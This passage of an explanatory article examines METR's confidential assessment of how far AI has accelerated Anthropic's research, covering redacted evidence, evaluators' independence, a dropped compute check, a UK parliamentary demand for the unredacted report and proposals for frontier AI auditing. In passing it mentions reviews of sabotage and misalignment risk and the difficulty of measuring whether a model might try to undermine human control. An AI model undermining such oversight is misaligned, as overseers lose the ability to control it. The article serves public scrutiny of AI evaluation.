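If AI makes researchers more productive, the company has good reason to buy more computing power to test their additional ideas. In the model, doubling both labour and compute doubles progress, and 55% of the gain (measured in logarithms) comes from labour and 45% from compute. If METR's 80% includes both effects, the part due directly to AI is 55% of 80%, or 44%. Tadepalli likewise puts AI's share below 50% and argues that regulators who want to slow AI progress should therefore focus more on limiting compute for research.

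This challenge is useful because anyone can examine the model and substitute other numbers. But Tadepalli infers from Anthropic's incentives that it increased its research compute in proportion, and the actual amounts are in the company's records. One could also argue that AI deserves credit for the extra compute if Anthropic bought it only because AI had made its researchers faster.

The exact share matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress. If the overall pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old rate, just short of doubling. If the overall pace has tripled and AI's share is the same, AI alone would have raised it to 2.6 times the old rate. METR considered both totals believable, so readers cannot tell from its published numbers whether Anthropic had reached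 the threshold.

Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who had not worked on the assessment, read it alongside the safety policy and thought the threshold had already been crossed. Five days after METR's report came out, Anthropic told investors the same thing.

### Private versions of Anthropic's risk reports

METR had also read a private version of the risk report that Anthropic published in August 2026. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

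Using figures in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator pointed to research running at 1.97 times its earlier pace. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

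Both versions could be accurate, since 1.97 is less than two. But readers of the public version would have thought Anthropic was safely below the threshold, while METR knew that Anthropic was unsure. Learning that Anthropic thought it might have passed a factor of two could not have helped a rival train a better model. Anthropic could have published that sentence and still kept the measurements behind it secret.

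In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but thought the report did not adequately support it. Anthropic relied on a survey of how employees used the model, which had a small sample, unhelpful framing and overly coarse answer options. It also counted one missing response as a "no" and overlooked the chance of AI greatly accelerating research before being able to automate it fully.

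METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because of evidence from after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. Confidential review worked well in this case. METR found errors that a reader of the published summary might have missed, and Anthropic was expected to update its report in response. METR could make all of its criticisms without revealing how Anthropic trains its models.

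The February report contained no specific redactions for METR to assess, but it relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and the survey, none of which Anthropic published in full. METR says in its updated review that it did not consider whether leaving this material out was appropriate.

METR assessed five redactions in a separate Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. Anthropic had labelled four as protecting intellectual property and one as protecting public safety. METR largely accepted the labels, but noted that one of the four passages was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property, and that the public-safety redaction also protected Anthropic's operational security. A reviewer who has seen the redacted text can make such corrections in a sentence or two without revealing any of it.

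Some evidence is difficult to share even in summary. When Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it attributed the model's unusually large improvement to human research rather than to help from AI. It called its interviews with the people responsible its most direct evidence, but also "the piece we are least able to substantiate publicly". To show that people had made the discoveries, Anthropic would have had to explain what they were. METR later judged that other factors probably played a large part in the acceleration of late 2025. That is broadly consistent with Anthropic's account, but METR's judgement also relies partly on evidence the public cannot see.

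### Who decides what evaluators can publish

In September 2026, Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". A few days later, OpenAI agreed that evaluators should have "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, citing two people familiar with the negotiations.

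The companies were worried that evaluators working in their offices might take secrets to rivals. Negotiators discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring evaluators based at one company from working at another at the same time. Such a bar would reduce leaks, but it would also weaken evaluations in a small field, because someone who has seen inside several companies can better tell whether one company's practices are unusual.

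Another person with knowledge of such reviews told Reuters that the information companies most want to protect can be the same information evaluators need to judge a model's risk. METR's assessment of Anthropic shows why. An evaluator can use an estimate of algorithmic progress to determine whether AI development is accelerating, but a rival could learn from the same estimate how much there is to gain from better methods.

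Two days after the Reuters article, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team now had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious people and some, such as information on computing power and training, was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would therefore examine the material privately and publish "evidence and reasoned conclusions".

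METR's team had six members. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reported that Anthropic would have no veto over publication of the team's risk analysis. But Anthropic kept the right to require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

Anthropic had more power over METR's earlier work. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, and METR then approved the final text. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under terms that let Anthropic veto it or redact any part. Anthropic redacted nothing, and its comments led METR to make only minor changes.

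| METR's work in 2026 | What METR used | Anthropic's rights | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 evaluation, September | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview and ten working days with the model | Review and edit the summary | METR approved the edited text |
| Misalignment review, October | Anthropic's internal risk report | Veto publication or redact anything | No redactions |
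| Research acceleration assessment, November | Eleven weeks of internal data and interviews | Redact non-public information | Anthropic removed most of the most informative evidence |

Anthropic redacted the most under the terms that gave it the least formal power. By then, METR had learned far more and so had more confidential information it could reveal. A report may therefore have no redactions simply because the evaluator saw little that the developer wanted to keep secret.

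METR's November report also shows how narrow a promise of no editorial control can be. METR alone decided its methods and conclusions, and it published its main findings, as Amodei had said evaluators should be able to do. But Anthropic controlled most of the evidence readers would have needed to judge those findings.

### Payment, jobs and a cancelled check

METR took no payment for the assessment, so unlike a financial auditor paid by the business it audits, it had no fee to lose by criticising Anthropic. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

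Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no shares in the companies they assess and should not depend on them financially. But anyone who evaluates a company's private records depends on its cooperation, and METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. The February review is some evidence that METR will criticise Anthropic anyway.

Companies also like to hire the people best qualified to evaluate them. One member of the METR team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the same conflict review that person's work. That is a reasonable precaution for one employee, but it doesn't remove the conflict of interest for others who might want a job at an AI company later.

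Anthropic also chose its evaluator, and is working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as well. It has had early discussions with others, including Hugging Face. Having several evaluators could help if they examine the same question independently, but it could also let a company give its most awkward questions to the evaluator likely to be most lenient. Some experts told Reuters that without agreed standards or laws, the companies could dictate how outsiders examine them.

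A developer can limit an investigation without redacting anything in the report. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped the check midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. The public knows this only because METR was allowed to disclose it. An evaluator's right to disclose what it was not allowed to investigate is therefore at least as important as its right to disclose redactions, because readers could not otherwise tell from the report that a question had been dropped.

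### A request from Parliament

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee was already looking into AI safety and had invited Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to a hearing in October. The committee's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) lists possible questions, including whether companies should decide for themselves which models need independent testing.

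On 27 November the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, asked Anthropic for METR's unredacted report. Faisal (2026), in *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*, reported that Anthropic had until 4 December to supply it or explain each redaction.

White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on the day of the deadline. White wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, but that the missing information was "highly commercially sensitive" and could accelerate other developers. White gave this explanation for the redactions as a whole rather than for each one. White accepted that withholding the information "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work", and called this a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

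Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. He accepted that Anthropic had a case for withholding commercially sensitive material from the public, but argued that it could still show the material privately to a committee with a duty to examine AI's risks. He added that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition with each other ahead of public safety.

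Byrne is right that Anthropic's first answer does not cover his second request, because MPs are not going to train a rival to Claude. Anthropic had also shown the material to METR, so it was evidently willing to let some outsiders see it under suitable conditions.

Anthropic has a better argument than the one in its letter. It could hold METR to a contract, but it would have little recourse if a parliamentary committee published the report, because parliamentary privilege protects such publication. Each additional reader also makes a leak more likely. The committee could address some of these concerns by reading the report in a secure room without taking copies, or by asking the UK's AI Security Institute, which already works with Anthropic, to read it and advise members.

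The committee would need expert advice in any case, since MPs are unlikely to be able to interpret the evidence alone if METR's staff and Anthropic's researchers struggled to. But MPs could learn whether the redactions were as necessary as Anthropic claims, and could ask METR about its reasoning with the evidence in front of them.

Commons committees can formally demand documents but can do little to punish a refusal, especially by a foreign company. The US Congress has more power over a company based in California. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for what it knows. He would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them if Anthropic would not otherwise have allowed the investigation.

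### Auditing before there are standards

Miles Brundage and colleagues argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) that public disclosure cannot be enough, because many details relevant to safety are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. They want auditors with deep and secure access to verify developers' claims and compare their practices with relevant standards. The paper proposes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit to continuous checks designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. METR's work at Anthropic was much closer to the time-limited audit, since it lasted eleven weeks and used data that Anthropic selected or could refuse to provide.

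Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, is sceptical that evaluators are ready for such work. Financial auditors can check a company's accounts against accounting rules, but there are no similar rules for the risk that people will lose control of AI. Cotra argues that companies' claims about this risk are mostly too vague to verify or disprove, and that scientists have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. For now, Cotra wants outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can form their own views.

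Cotra expects three benefits from this. Companies could learn about each other's safety practices in enough detail to copy them. Scientists outside the industry could help set standards, and they have more reason to favour caution because they gain less from faster progress. Readers could judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one.

Cotra accepts that readers would generally have to trust evaluators not to lie, but thinks readers should not have to trust the evaluators' judgement on difficult scientific questions. METR's August 2026 investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face omitted its prompts and code, but Cotra thought it gave careful readers enough evidence that "your interpretation of what it means is about as good as mine".

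The Anthropic assessment falls well short of that standard, because readers had to rely on METR's judgement about evidence that members of METR's own team interpreted differently. Cotra's argument is strongest here because there is no agreed method of calculating how much AI accelerates research. A trusted evaluator could apply such a method in private and report the answer, but without one the answer depends partly on who interprets the evidence.

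But the evidence METR saw is also an awkward case for Cotra's proposal. If rivals copy a company's published method for monitoring its models, everyone may be safer, but if they copy the research methods that it reports brought the largest gains, progress may accelerate further. Cotra accepts that evaluators will have to redact some intellectual property, and much of what METR saw at Anthropic was material of that kind.

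Anthropic could reduce the public's dependence on METR without publishing the research methods by letting a second evaluator study the same files and make its own estimates before seeing METR's. If the second team also arrived at a figure near two and gave AI most of the credit, readers would have better reason to believe both conclusions. An estimate of 1.3 would show that the redacted evidence was as ambiguous as METR had warned.
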